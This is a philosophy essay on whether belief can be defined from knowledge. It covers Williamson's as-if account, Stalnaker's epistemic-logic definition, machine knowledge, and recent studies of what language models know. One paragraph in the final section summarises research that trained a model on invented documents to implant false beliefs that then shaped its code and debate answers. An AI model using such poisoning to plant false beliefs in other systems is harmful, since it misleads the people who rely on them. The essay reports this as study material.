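If believing a proposition means treating it in *most* ways as if one knew it, those ways have to be counted. A logician who does not believe that the moon is cheddar might still work out what follows from it: that the moon is cheddar or Paris is in France, that the moon is cheddar or Paris is in Spain, and so on without end. He would draw the same conclusions if he knew that the moon was cheddar, so in infinitely many ways he treats the proposition as if he knew it. It is hard to see how the ways in which he treats it differently could outnumber these.

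If the conversation determines which ways of treating a proposition count, then Joan again counts as believing that it is not raining when two people are discussing whether she uses that proposition as a premise. If they are instead discussing where John is, they have not raised any way of treating propositions. Someone who believes that it is raining might then count as not believing it, just because the speakers are discussing something else.

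A more promising suggestion is to ignore any difference that has the same explanation as the person's lack of knowledge. The burglar's belief rests on a mistake, which explains both why he would give it up if he found nothing under the bed and why he does not know. Ignoring this difference gives the right result for him.

It gives the wrong result for Kolya, who is sitting opposite a closed door with a sculpture behind it. The door opens long enough for him to see the sculpture, but his eyes are closed. He has never considered whether there is a sculpture there. He doesn't know there is one because he wasn't looking, and this also explains why he doesn't rely on that proposition, assert it or do anything else he would do if he knew. If we ignore all these differences, Kolya counts as believing that there is a sculpture there, though the thought has never crossed his mind. We would all likewise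 have countless beliefs about things we could easily have seen but didn't.

### Whether knowledge does any work in the definition

Williamson could say which way of treating a proposition matters, and he comes close when he calls reliance on a premise crucial to belief. Someone would then believe a proposition if she relies on it as a premise and would also do so if she knew it. But the second condition seems to add nothing, so the definition could be shortened to "To believe something is to rely on it as a premise." The same would be true if the definition named another way of treating the proposition, such as asserting it.

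This creates a dilemma. If the definition specifies the relevant way of treating a proposition, it doesn't need to mention knowledge. If it doesn't specify the way, it either gives wrong results in cases like Joan's and Kolya's or has to define the relevant similarities as those that make someone a believer, which is circular.

Hyman accepts that his definition may be circular. A circular account can still be informative if it shows how two notions are connected, as someone might explain "buyer" and "seller" together. Hyman can accept this because he does not think the concept of knowledge is basic. The circularity is a bigger problem for Williamson, because an account that explains belief partly in terms of belief does not put knowledge first.

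Williamson's most direct defence is that he never promised an exact definition, which is reasonable given how many other definitions in philosophy have failed. But a loose account should be unclear only where it is unclear whether someone believes something. The burglar clearly believes that there is a diamond in the house, so we need a reason to count his reliance on the premise and ignore how easily he would give it up.

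Another reply is that not all reliance is belief, and that knowledge helps to identify the kind that is. Williamson gives the example of engineers who use Newtonian mechanics in their calculations although they know it is not strictly true. He says they do not fully treat it as if they knew it, because they rely on it only through their belief that it is a good enough approximation. If the theory turned out to be exactly true, they could not say they had known it all along.

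This explains why the engineers do not believe the theory, but it mentions one of their beliefs, so it would be circular in a definition of belief. One could avoid the circularity by saying that they rely on the theory only because they also rely on the premise that it is accurate enough. But neither explanation mentions knowledge. Joan's case can also be explained simply without mentioning knowledge, since she does not use "it is not raining" to decide whether to take an umbrella.

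Belief also may not always require reliance in reasoning. Suppose a woman's brain does all its reasoning in one separate region, and a surgeon removes that region. She still remembers her address and tells people what it is, and she would be surprised to find strangers living there. She seems to believe that she lives there, even though she can no longer use that as a premise. A defender could extend the definition to include remembering, asserting and being surprised, and could say that these belong together because they are all typical of people who know something. But this would again leave open how many of them belief requires.

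I think the best defence of Williamson's approach is to distinguish sorting cases from explaining them. A description of a decoy duck's shape and paint that never mentions real ducks might pick out every decoy, but it would not explain why decoys have that shape and paint.

The phrase "relying on a premise" might pick out every case of belief without explaining why creatures have beliefs. Williamson explains belief by claiming that acting on what one knows is the basic form of intelligent life, and that creatures able to do this will also sometimes act on what they merely believe. If he is right, knowledge can come first in explaining belief even if an exact definition of belief would not mention knowledge. But the definition alone does not show this, so the argument for it has to rest on the role of knowledge in the lives of such creatures.

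### Believing what nobody could know

Another difficulty concerns propositions that nobody could know. The woman of faith may well believe that *there is a god and nobody knows that there is*. This could be true, but nobody could know it:

1. Suppose that Anna knows that there is a god and nobody knows that there is.
2. She then knows both parts, so she knows that there is a god.
3. She also knows that nobody knows that there is a god.
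4. Knowing is factive, so nobody knows that there is a god.
5. This contradicts step 2, so Anna cannot know it.

The reasoning comes from a proof that Frederic Fitch published in 1963. Williamson recounts that Fitch credited it to an anonymous referee, who turned out to be the logician Alonzo Church.

Under the definition, the woman believes this proposition if she treats it as she would if she knew it. But she does not know it in any possible situation. On the standard theory of such conditionals, "if A were so, B would be so" is true if B holds in all the closest possible situations in which A holds. When A is impossible, there are no such situations, so the conditional is true whatever B is. An atheist who rejects the proposition therefore treats it as she would if she knew it, and the definition implies that she believes it. If we restrict the definition to things that someone could know,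 it no longer covers the woman's belief.

Some philosophers reject the standard theory because it gives odd results in other cases. Thomas Hobbes tried to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, which is impossible with ruler and compasses. It seems true that sick children in the mountains of South America would not have cared if he had secretly succeeded, and false that they would have cared. We could therefore consider impossible situations too, and say that the atheist would accept the proposition if she knew it.

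This does not help definitions like Hyman's, which concern how a person acts in general. Let B be the exact way Joan is behaving now, in every detail. She has no opinion about whether she is behaving in way B. If she knew that she was, it would be true, so she would be behaving in way B. Since she *is* behaving in way B, she is acting as she would if she knew, and the definition implies that she believes she is behaving in way B.

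On a better repair, a person believes a proposition if she treats it as she would treat some knowable proposition if she knew that proposition. The woman of faith relies on the claim that there is a god and nobody knows there is, just as she would rely on the time of a bus if she knew it. The atheist does not rely on the claim, so she does not count as believing it. Joan's overall behaviour no longer matters, because the comparison is between ways of treating particular propositions.

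Williamson's original wording has much the same advantage, since it compares how someone treats a proposition with how people treat things they know. But the repair does not settle which ways of treating a proposition count, so it does not resolve the dilemma about the role of knowledge.

### Outright belief and confidence

The as-if account is about what philosophers call outright belief, which differs from a high degree of confidence. Williamson illustrates the difference with Lottie, who has one of 10,000 tickets in a fair lottery. She knows that her chance of losing is 0.9999 and bets accordingly, but she cautiously avoids forming a belief about whether she will lose. Her ticket then wins. Lottie was not mistaken about anything, though she would have been if she had believed she would lose. She based her decisions on the premise that her chance of losing was 0.9999, not on the premise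 that she would lose.

Even the highest possible degree of confidence may fall short of belief. Suppose Indira knows that someone will toss a fair coin infinitely many times. The probability that the first *n* tosses all land heads is (1/2)^*n*, which approaches 0 as *n* grows. The infinite sequence of all heads therefore has probability 0, and so does every other infinite sequence. This means that, for each sequence, the probability that it will not occur is 1. If Indira believed outright of each sequence that it would not occur, she would rule out every possible outcome, although she knows that one of them will occur.

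Outright belief also makes some reasoning easier. If a man believes that his keys are in the car or on the desk, and then learns that they are not in the car, he can conclude that they are on the desk. If he is instead 80% confident of each premise, the chance that they are in the car is 20%, so the chance that they are on the desk is between 60% and 80%. He cannot work out a more exact figure from those two confidence levels alone.

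MacFarlane (2023) argues in *Belief* that belief serves mainly to help people coordinate with one another, though he says epistemologists usually take its point to be supplying premises. If he is right, the as-if account may describe something beliefs often do but not their main purpose.

### The everyday sense of "believe"

The word "believe" often means something weaker than outright belief. Williamson discusses an argument for this by John Hawthorne, Daniel Rothschild and Levi Spectre. Suppose a football fan gives Liverpool a 30% chance of winning the league and every other team a smaller chance. If a friend asks which team she believes will win, she can sincerely answer "Liverpool". But she does not treat the claim that Liverpool will win as if she knew it, and she would be foolish to make plans based on it.

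Williamson replies that his account concerns outright belief, which ordinary speakers also talk about. A preacher who tells a congregation to believe that Jesus can save them is asking them to do more than think it likely. People also say that they "fully believe" something.

He compares the word with "red" to explain why it varies. A reddish-yellow apple may count as the red one among green apples, but not among bright red ones. He suggests that people similarly judge whether someone believes something by comparing her with typical believers, including people who know. When a question offers several answers, they choose the one that best fits her attitude. "Liverpool" is the best answer to "Which team does the fan think will win?", but "no" is the better answer to "Does she think Liverpool will win?", because she thinks they probably won't.

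This would give knowledge a role even in the weak everyday sense of "believe". But Williamson offers the explanation as a conjecture, and he warns that such comparisons can mislead people about what a word means. He also leaves open whether "believe" refers to outright belief always or only in some contexts.

The distinction matters for the claim that knowledge sets the standard for belief. It would be odd to object "You don't know that!" when the fan names Liverpool, so knowledge is much too high a standard for belief in the weak sense. Williamson applies the standard only to outright belief. But Rothschild objects that someone can say "I don't know Peter will come, but I fully believe it" without seeming irrational.

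Williamson answers that a rational person who fully believes both halves of this remark should also fully believe their combination, "Peter will come but I don't know that he will come". That sounds absurd, so he doubts that the original remark is as innocent as Rothschild suggests. The woman of faith likewise fully believes both that there is a god and that she does not know it. Williamson can say that her belief is genuine but botched. Anyone who sees nothing wrong with her faith has a reason to reject knowledge as the standard for belief, but can still accept that believing something is treating it as if one knew it.

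## A logical version of belief defined from knowledge

The as-if account is vague about how closely a believer has to resemble someone who knows. Logicians have an exact definition of belief that uses only knowledge and the word "not". On this definition, a person believes a proposition if she does not know that she does not know it.

The logical definition of belief resembles one that Williamson considered and gave up, on which someone believes a proposition when she has an attitude to it that, for all she knows, is knowing. The logical version doesn't mention an attitude and requires only that, for all she knows, she knows the proposition.

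### Knowing as ruling out situations

Epistemic logic, the formal study of reasoning about knowledge, began with Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Epistemic logic describes knowledge in terms of possible situations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* uses the example of Zoe, who does not know whether there is a hen in the yard. Some of the situations she considers possible have a hen in the yard, and others don't. If she looks out and sees the hen, she rules out the situations without one, and then she knows there is a hen there.

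A person knows that p if p is true in every situation she leaves open. Logicians write "she knows that p" as Kp and "not" as ¬. Because knowing is factive, she always leaves open her actual situation.

None of this analyses knowledge in simpler terms. A situation is open to Zoe if it is compatible with everything she knows, so one must already understand knowing to say which situations are open. Someone who thinks knowledge has no definition can use these models without inconsistency.

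### Not knowing that one does not know

The definition of belief is Bp = ¬K¬Kp. Wolfgang Lenzen studied it in 1979, and Stalnaker defended it philosophically in *On Logics of Knowledge and Belief* (2006). In *The Topology of Belief, Belief Revision and Defeasible Knowledge*, Baltag, Bezhanishvili and colleagues call Stalnaker's theory the only earlier formal account they know of that starts from knowledge and weakens it to get belief.

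In terms of situations, a person believes p if she leaves open at least one situation in which she knows p. Suppose that p is the proposition that Lincoln is President, and consider two situations that a well-informed citizen far from Washington might be in:

- In situation 1, Lincoln has just died and the citizen has not heard. He leaves open both situations.
- In situation 2, Lincoln is alive. The citizen leaves open only situation 2.

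In situation 2 he knows that Lincoln is President, and this is incompatible with Lincoln's being dead, so he rules out situation 1. Everything looks the same to him in both situations, but a person can rule out a situation in this sense without being able to tell by reflection that he has done so.

We can now work out what he knows and believes:

1. In situation 2, the only open situation is one where p is true, so he knows p.
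2. In situation 1, he leaves open situation 1 itself, where p is false, so he does not know p.
3. In situation 1, he also leaves open situation 2, where he knows p. He therefore does not know that he does not know p, so he believes p.
4. In situation 2, he knows p, so he cannot know that he does not know it. He therefore believes p there too.

| | p | Kp | K¬Kp | Bp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | false | false | false | true |
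| Situation 2 | true | true | false | true |

The citizen has a false belief in situation 1, although the definition mentions no attitude except knowing, which one can have only to truths.

### The principles behind the definition

Stalnaker derives the definition from principles that connect knowledge and belief. The proof needs four of them:

- Whoever knows something believes it.
- Nobody believes both a proposition and its negation.
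- Whoever believes something believes that she knows it.
- Whoever does not believe something knows that she does not believe it.

*Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* gives the proof in two halves. Suppose Anna believes p. Then she believes that she knows p, so she does not believe that she does not know p. Since she believes whatever she knows, she does not *know* that she does not know p.

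Suppose that Anna does not believe p. She knows this, and she knows that knowing requires believing, so she knows that she does not know p. Therefore, anyone who does not know that they do not know p believes p.

The third principle fits only a strong kind of belief, which Stalnaker calls "subjective certainty". The woman who takes a leap of faith lacks it, because she knows that she does not know, so the definition does not count her as a believer. A defender can reply that there are several kinds of belief, as Lenzen held. He called a kind close to Stalnaker's "being convinced". But the as-if account does count the woman as a believer, so the logical definition leaves out some cases of outright belief.

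The fourth principle is open to doubt even for strong belief. The member of the religious sect who keeps his pension seems to lack the belief that the world will end next year without knowing that he lacks it. Presumably he also doesn't know that he doesn't know the world will end, so the definition wrongly counts him as believing it. Without the fourth principle, what a person knows no longer determines what she believes.

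Someone who has never heard of quarks raises a similar problem. She cannot know that she does not know that protons contain quarks, so the definition, taken literally, implies that she believes they do. The models avoid this only by idealising her. In them, if she does not know the proposition in any situation she leaves open, she counts as knowing that she does not know it, whether or not she has the concept of a quark.

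### Why beliefs do not contradict each other

The definition alone does not rule out contradictory beliefs. Suppose a man at a fork is sure that he once learned which road leads to the harbour, but he wavers between left and right. He might leave open one situation in which he knows it is the left road and another in which he knows it is the right one, and by the definition he would then believe that it is the left road and also believe that it is the right one.

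Logicians exclude this by requiring that any two situations a person leaves open share a further situation that she would leave open in both. The proof is short:

1. Suppose that she believes both p and not-p.
2. She then leaves open a situation x in which she knows p, and a situation y in which she knows not-p.
3. By the requirement, there is a situation z that she leaves open both in x and in y.
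4. Since she knows p in x, p is true in z. Since she knows not-p in y, p is false in z.
5. This is impossible, so she does not believe both.

The Lincoln model meets the requirement because the citizen leaves situation 2 open whichever situation he is in. Stalnaker's preferred logic of knowledge, S4.2, includes the requirement. S4.2 gives an acceptable result for the man at the fork only by excluding him, as described, from its models. Most of us would say he believes neither answer, but the definition does not explain why.

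### Knowing that one knows

The standard version also assumes that anyone who knows something knows that they know it. Philosophers call this positive introspection, or the KK principle. According to Williamson, Cook Wilson held a strong form of it. Stalnaker accepts it provisionally, while Williamson rejects it because he thinks knowledge often requires a margin for error.

Suppose a man can judge the height of a tree by eye only to within a metre. If the tree is 20 metres tall, he cannot rule out any height from 19 to 21 metres, but he knows that it is taller than 18.5 metres. If it were 19 metres tall, he could not rule out heights down to 18 metres, so he would not know that it is taller than 18.5 metres. When the tree is 20 metres tall, he cannot rule out that it is 19 metres tall, so he does not know that he knows it is taller than 18.5 metres.

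The definition of belief gives strange results for this man:

- He leaves open that the tree is 21 metres tall. If it were, he would leave open only heights from 20 to 22 metres, and would know that it is taller than 19.5. He therefore believes that it is taller than 19.5 metres.
- He leaves open that it is 19 metres tall, in which case he would know that it is shorter than 20.5. He therefore believes that it is shorter than 20.5 metres.
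- Whatever its height, he leaves open a range of two metres, so he could never know that it is between 19.5 and 20.5. He therefore does not believe that it is.

*Knowledge, Belief, Normality, and Introspection* proves that, without positive introspection, the definition allows someone to believe two things without believing their conjunction, even though the conjunction obviously follows. With positive introspection and the requirement about shared situations, anyone who believes two things always believes their conjunction too.

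Neither half of Stalnaker's proof uses positive introspection, so giving it up does not refute his derivation. The same paper shows that beliefs still combine if we drop positive introspection but keep his other principles. So someone who accepts the description of the man and the tree also has to reject one of those other principles. Williamson already has reason to do so, because he denies that people can always tell what they believe.

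### Which notion fixes the other

In Stalnaker's logic, what a person knows fixes what she believes, but not the other way round. To see this, we can add to the Lincoln model a situation 3, in which an assassin has fired at Lincoln and missed. The citizen has heard nothing and still believes, correctly, that Lincoln is President. One philosopher thinks that because of the near miss the citizen doesn't know this, so in situation 3 his knowledge leaves open all three situations. Another thinks the citizen still knows it, so his knowledge leaves open only situations 2 and 3.

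They can still agree about all his beliefs. Whichever situation he is in, he leaves situation 2 open, so anything he knows must be true in situation 2. If he is in situation 2, he knows everything that is true in it. So on both views, he believes exactly what is true in situation 2.

This result suits the knowledge-first approach, but it depends on the principle that whoever believes something believes that she knows it. Halpern, Samet and Segev (2009), in *Defining Knowledge in Terms of Belief*, studied logics that leave this principle out. They distinguished three things that "definable" might mean, which for belief come to the following:

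- *Explicit definability*: the principles of the logic entail a definition of belief in terms of knowledge.
- *Implicit definability*: the principles allow only one account of what a person believes, given what she knows.
- *Reducibility*: if we add a definition of belief to the laws of knowledge alone, all the principles about belief follow, and nothing new follows about knowledge.

They proved that belief is neither explicitly nor implicitly definable from knowledge in any of the logics they considered. Belief is reducible to knowledge in the logic S4.4, by Lenzen's formula Bp = ¬K¬Kp. But in the same logic, knowledge is also reducible to belief, if we define knowing as having a true belief. Lenzen had already shown that the two definitions lead to the same system.

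Almost nobody thinks that knowledge is just true belief. Halpern and colleagues conclude that logics no stronger than S4.4 do not capture the difference. Stalnaker's logic has a similar limitation. It allows true beliefs that are not knowledge, such as the citizen's in situation 3 on the first philosopher's view, but all its laws would still hold if knowledge were just true belief.

A philosopher who puts belief first can also use the formal work. According to Baltag and colleagues, Stalnaker showed that in a special case his notion of knowledge coincides with *undefeated* true belief, which is true belief that no new true evidence would overturn. They extend this result to a wider class of models. Undefeated belief depends on how someone would revise her beliefs as well as on what she believes now. The same models can suit either order of explanation, so the formula cannot settle whether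 knowledge or belief comes first.

### Machines that cannot be wrong

Computer scientists use a notion of knowledge that applies directly to machines. *What Can Machines Know?* (Fagin, Halpern and Vardi 1986) distinguishes two ways of ascribing knowledge to a machine. The first is based on the information in the machine's data structures. The second, the situated-automata approach associated with Stanley Rosenschein, is based on the information that the machine's state carries about its surroundings. On this approach, a component of a system knows p if p is true in every possible state of the whole system in which that component has the same internal state.

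Suppose a water tank has a controller whose only internal state is whether a float switch is on or off. If the switch can be on only when the water is above a certain line, then whenever it is on, the controller knows the water is above the line, even though it contains no sentence about water. *The Synthesis Of Digital Machines With Probable Epistemic Properties* makes the general point that a correlation between a machine's state and its environment is enough for knowledge, so the machine need not store any formulas.

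Now suppose the switch sometimes sticks in the "on" position after the water has fallen. In some possible states of the system, the switch is then on while the water is low. The controller therefore never knows that the water is high, even when the switch is working properly.

But the controller knows that it does not know this. Whether it knows p depends only on its internal state, so if it does not know p in one state of the system, it also does not know p in any other state of the system in which its internal state is the same. Negative introspection is the general principle that if one does not know something, one knows that one does not know it. The logic that includes both negative and positive introspection is called S5.

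Together with the definition of belief, negative introspection makes belief the same as knowledge:

1. If the machine does not know p, it knows that it does not know p. So if Bp, that is ¬K¬Kp, then Kp.
2. If the machine knows p, it cannot know that it does not know p, because knowing is factive. So if Kp, then Bp.

Since Bp is equivalent to Kp and the machine can know only truths, it can never have a false belief. But if the tank is nearly empty and the controller shuts off the inflow because the switch is stuck, it is natural to say that the controller wrongly treats the tank as full. Leaving aside whether a controller has a mind, the definition gives us no way to describe this error.

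The problem does not come from Lenzen's formula alone. Suppose a person wrongly believes that she knows p. By negative introspection, she knows that she does not know it, so she also believes that she does not, and her beliefs contradict each other. Baltag and colleagues say that essentially all philosophers reject negative introspection, because people plainly make mistakes about what they know.

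An engineer could allow for the controller's mistake by giving it a separate notion of belief, on which it believes whatever is true in all the *normal* states of the system compatible with its internal state. In normal states the switch works, so a controller with a stuck switch falsely believes that the water is high. But another engineer could agree with her about everything the controller knows and disagree about which states are normal, and so about what it believes. This illustrates Halpern, Samet and Segev's result that even S5 knowledge does not determine belief.

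The computer scientists' notion of knowledge also differs from human knowledge in that a machine can know something it has no way to compute. Fagin and colleagues call this knowledge "external" because the designer uses it to reason about the system, while the machine cannot use it to answer questions. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge*, say that the standard model does not assume that agents compute what they know. A machine that stores a 500-digit number knows the number's prime factors in this sense, even if it has no program for finding them, because the factors are the same in every possible state.

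### Turing machines

Hyun Song Shin and Timothy Williamson took a different approach in "Representing the Knowledge of Turing Machines" (1994), limiting what an agent can know to what a Turing machine could work out. A Turing machine is an idealised computer with a fixed program and unlimited memory.

Bacharach and Mongin (1994), in *Epistemic Logic and the Foundations of Game Theory*, describe the construction, in which a Turing machine starts from a stock of facts together with some logic and mathematics, including a formal theory of arithmetic, and knows whatever follows. What it knows is recursively enumerable, meaning a program could list all of it if it ran for ever. Shin and Williamson found that the logic of this knowledge is S4, which includes positive introspection, and proved that a Turing machine's knowledge cannot satisfy negative introspection.

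A machine that knows enough arithmetic and makes no mistakes cannot always know when it does not know something. If it could, then for every proposition p, either p or the statement that the machine does not know p would eventually appear on its list. We could then find out whether it knows p by waiting to see which one appears. But logicians proved in the 1930s that no program can decide this in every case for such a machine.

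The proof that belief collapses into knowledge therefore does not apply to these machines. There must be some p that the machine does not know, and does not know that it does not know. By Lenzen's definition, the machine believes this p. But the definition does not work well here either, because S4 does not require that any two open situations share a further one, so a machine can count as believing both a proposition and its negation.

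It would also be hard to find out which things such a machine believes but does not know. We can show that it knows p, and therefore believes p, by running it until p appears on the list. To show that it believes p but does not know it, we would have to establish that neither p nor the statement that it does not know p will ever appear, and we could not establish that by running the machine for any length of time.

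## What could count as a language model's knowledge

To work out what a model believes from what it knows, we need a way to find out what it knows. Researchers often write about a language model's "knowledge" without defining it. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) turned each of five definitions from philosophy into a condition that a model might meet.

### Five definitions and a survey

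Fierro and colleagues count a model as believing a proposition if its confidence in the proposition is high compared with the alternatives. For example, a model believes that Paris is the capital of France if its confidence in that sentence is high compared with its confidence in the same sentence about Lyon. Four of their five definitions of knowledge build on belief.

| Definition, and the philosopher they cite | Condition for a model to know p | Built on belief |
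|---|---|---|
| True belief (Crispin Sartwell) | p is true, and the model believes p, believes everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that rules p out | Yes |
| Justified true belief (Robert Nozick) | p is true, the model believes p, and there is a justification, such as sound reasoning or a training document that states p | Yes |
| Knowledge as basic (Williamson) | p is in the model's "knowledge bank" | No |
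| Intellectual virtue (Linda Zagzebski) | p is true, and the model believes p only because it aims at truth | Yes |
| Correct prediction (J. L. Austin) | the model probably has true beliefs, in the first sense, about p and its relevant consequences | Yes |

Whether a model knows even a simple fact can depend on the definition of knowledge. Llama-3-8B, a small open model, answered that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do. These answers contradict each other, so the model does not know that platypuses are mammals on the true-belief definition. It does know this on the justified-belief definition, because it could explain correctly why they are mammals, and on the prediction definition, because the rule about eggs is right for most mammals. The true-belief definition is too strict for people as well, since nobody believes everything that follows from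 what they believe.

The definition that Fierro and colleagues attribute to Williamson differs from his view. They describe his view as relativist, and their logical version of it drops the principle that whatever is known is true. For Williamson, knowing is factive, so a store that could contain falsehoods would not be a store of knowledge. Fierro and colleagues also consider a reading on which a model knows whatever it outputs, and rightly say that this would make knowledge indistinguishable from belief. They report that nobody has yet identified a component of a model that holds only knowledge.

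They then asked philosophers and computer scientists to rate statements of the five definitions from 1 to 5. In the table, 1 and 2 count as disagreeing, and 4 and 5 as agreeing.

| Definition | Philosophers | Computer scientists |
|---|---|---|
| True belief | 49% disagreed | 52% agreed |
| Justified true belief | 47% agreed, 34% disagreed | 57% agreed |
| Knowledge as basic | 84% disagreed | 57% disagreed |
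| Intellectual virtue | 62% agreed | 57% agreed |
| Correct prediction | 60% disagreed | 31% agreed, 36% disagreed |

The paper reports 105 respondents, though its abstract mentions 100. About half were philosophers and just over a third were computer scientists. The researchers recruited these volunteers mainly through mailing lists. When asked whether language models have knowledge now, 11% of the philosophers said yes and 54% said no, while 34% of the computer scientists said yes and 31% said no. More respondents, 24% of the philosophers and 55% of the computer scientists, thought models could have knowledge in theory. The answers about whether models have knowledge now concern the models of 2024, which were much weaker than today's. The heavy vote against knowledge as basic is weak evidence against Williamson's theory if respondents were rejecting a version in which knowledge doesn't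 require truth.

### Facts that a model encodes but does not state

Experimenters need a definition they can compute. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, define a model's knowledge of a fact by how well the model ranks possible answers. They pair each correct answer with each plausible incorrect one, score both using information from the model, and calculate the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher.

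One of their questions was which company makes the Volvo B58, which is a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, so the question is harder than it looks. Among six candidate answers, two were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were incorrect, which gives eight pairs. The result for the model Gemma 2 9B depended on where the scores came from:

| Source of the score | Pairs ranked correctly |
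|---|---|
| Probability that the model writes the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 |
| Probability of "True" when the model is asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| A probe on the model's internal activity | 8 of 8 |

Gekhman and colleagues say that a model has *hidden knowledge* when scores from its internal activity rank answers better than any score from its output probabilities. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion weights on about 1,700 questions about people's spouses, products' manufacturers, musicians' record labels and books' authors. For each question they sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it had not appeared, and used another language model to judge which answers were correct. To get scores from internal activity, they trained a probe on separate questions, mostly ones that the model could already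 answer.

The probe did better than every output score for all three models and all four types of question. On average it scored 40% higher than the best alternative, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, offer a less dramatic explanation for some findings of this kind. They asked a model with 0.6 billion weights whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of them did, and the model answered "yes" every time. A probe could separate the valid conclusions from the invalid ones almost perfectly. The difference between the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" could separate them nearly as well, because it always favoured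 "yes" but was larger for valid conclusions. Moving the cut-off between the two answers raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without access to the model's internal activity.

A badly placed cut-off cannot explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because moving it would not change how the answers rank. But Villuri and colleagues also found that, when models write their own answers, ten visible features of the text predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. A probe's success is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge unless researchers have also tried to predict correctness from the text alone.

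*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses behaviour rather than probes to distinguish *encoding* a fact from *knowing* it. A model encodes a fact if it usually supplies the missing piece when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. To know the fact, it must usually answer all four questions about it, which differ in wording and direction. For example, a model should say both where Oasis played their first gig and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

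GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, both since superseded, encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts. They failed to recall 26–34% of the facts when they had to answer immediately, and 11–12% when they could reason first. The same model could therefore count as knowing almost all of these facts or only about two thirds of them, depending on whether it must answer every question about a fact correctly or just one.

### A favoured answer that happens to be true

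In each of these methods, researchers find something in the model that favours one answer, then compare that answer with a reference for what is true. The plainest example is *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), which treats a model as having the relevant knowledge when a probe on its internal activity picks the correct option.

This is the older order of explanation, which starts with a belief-like state and adds truth. The Volvo example shows that the truth comes from outside the model. Suppose BMW had made the B58 bus, so that "BMW" and "BMW Group" were the correct answers, and the model were the same. The probe's scores would not change, but they would put the correct answer first in only three of the eight pairs, so the model's "knowledge" would fall from 100% to 38%.

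Williamson also holds that a change in the world can end someone's knowledge, as Lincoln's death did for people who had not heard of it. The measurement poses a difficulty for a knowledge-first inquiry because it starts from a state that the model could just as well have towards a falsehood. Anyone using the result to find out what the model *believes* would already have relied on a belief-like state to get it.

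The state may not even be belief-like. On the as-if account, believing that Volvo makes the bus involves relying on that as a premise. When asked directly, Gemma gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability of being correct, and it was far more likely to write "BMW". Gekhman and colleagues compare such cases to having a word on the tip of one's tongue, but a person in that state can usually reject wrong suggestions, and in doing so she relies on what she knows. If the model never uses the information, the probe has found only something that could support a belief.

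### A state that would be absent if the answer were false

A knowledge-first measurement would need to identify a state that in some way guarantees that a proposition is true. One option is a state that the model would not be in if the proposition were false. Nozick proposed a condition like this for human knowledge, although Fierro and colleagues cite him only for justified true belief.

To test this, suppose two companies train identical models on identical documents, and one document says that a certain lighthouse opened in 1871. The first company got this document from a harbour authority that keeps careful records. The second got it from an archive where a vandal had replaced every date with a random one, and by luck the random date for the lighthouse was correct. The two models end up with the same weights, so both answer "1871" and every probe gives the same reading for both.

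Yet plausibly only the first model could know when the lighthouse opened. If it had opened in 1874, the authority would have recorded that date and the first model would have learned it, while the second would still have learned 1871. The condition separates the two cases correctly, but the difference lies in the history of the documents, so nobody could find it by examining the models, as with the two robots whose circuits were identical.

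Experiments with false documents confirm that a model's internal state follows the text it was trained on. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 invented documents about each of 24 false claims, for example that people usually bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. The model then used the false temperature when writing code for a smart oven, and models trained this way often defended such claims in debate. For many of the claims, the model's internal activity also resembled its activity for true statements.

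The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge of the world, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. These were easier to dislodge, and probes could distinguish them from facts. The probes may detect a conflict with the rest of what the model has learned, and a true but surprising discovery could cause the same conflict. Their success therefore does not show that the model has an internal sign of falsehood.

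Models also make mistakes that nobody planted. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, give the example of Barack Obama, whose name often appears near "Chicago" in training text. This association could help a model say correctly that he taught law there, but it can also lead it to say wrongly that he was born there. The researchers collected errors that depended strongly on such associations and compared the model activity behind them with the activity behind correct answers. The two were so similar that existing error-detection methods did little better than chance on many of these errors. The state the researchers could measure reflected recall of an association, whether or not the answer was true.

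Nozick's condition would not be enough even if researchers could test it perfectly. It excludes too much of what people know, such as what the woman learns when her colleague tells her that he is gay. It also excludes nothing in mathematics. There is no possible situation in which 1,009 is not prime, so a model that had picked up this fact from the vandal's archive would pass automatically.

### Reaching the answer by the right route

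The other option is to count only answers that a model reached in certain ways. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) took a step in this direction using OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers have published all the training text. It could therefore compare questions drawn from that text with questions about events after the models' release.

The largest model the researchers tested chose the correct option for 80–83% of the questions drawn from its training text. It also chose correctly for about 44% of the questions about later events, although the researchers had removed every question that any of the three models could answer without seeing the options. Under the common procedure, the correct choices about later events might count as knowledge. But the model had no report of those events, so it presumably got many of the answers right by guessing or by eliminating unlikely options.

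Training on a document that states the answer is not enough for knowledge. The second lighthouse model also learned its date from a document. Ye and colleagues traced what the models were exposed to but not whether it was reliable, and a model may also have reached its answer from something other than the document that states it.

One could test the source's reliability by checking many facts from it together. Suppose a model has learned 1,000 dates from the harbour authority and 1,000 from the vandal's archive, and that 990 of the first group and 10 of the second are correct. Checking answers one by one would count the archive's 10 correct dates as knowledge, while taking its 1% success rate into account would exclude them. But the result depends on how one groups the facts. If the vandal had overlooked the pages on lighthouses, those pages would be reliable even though the archive as a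 whole would not be.

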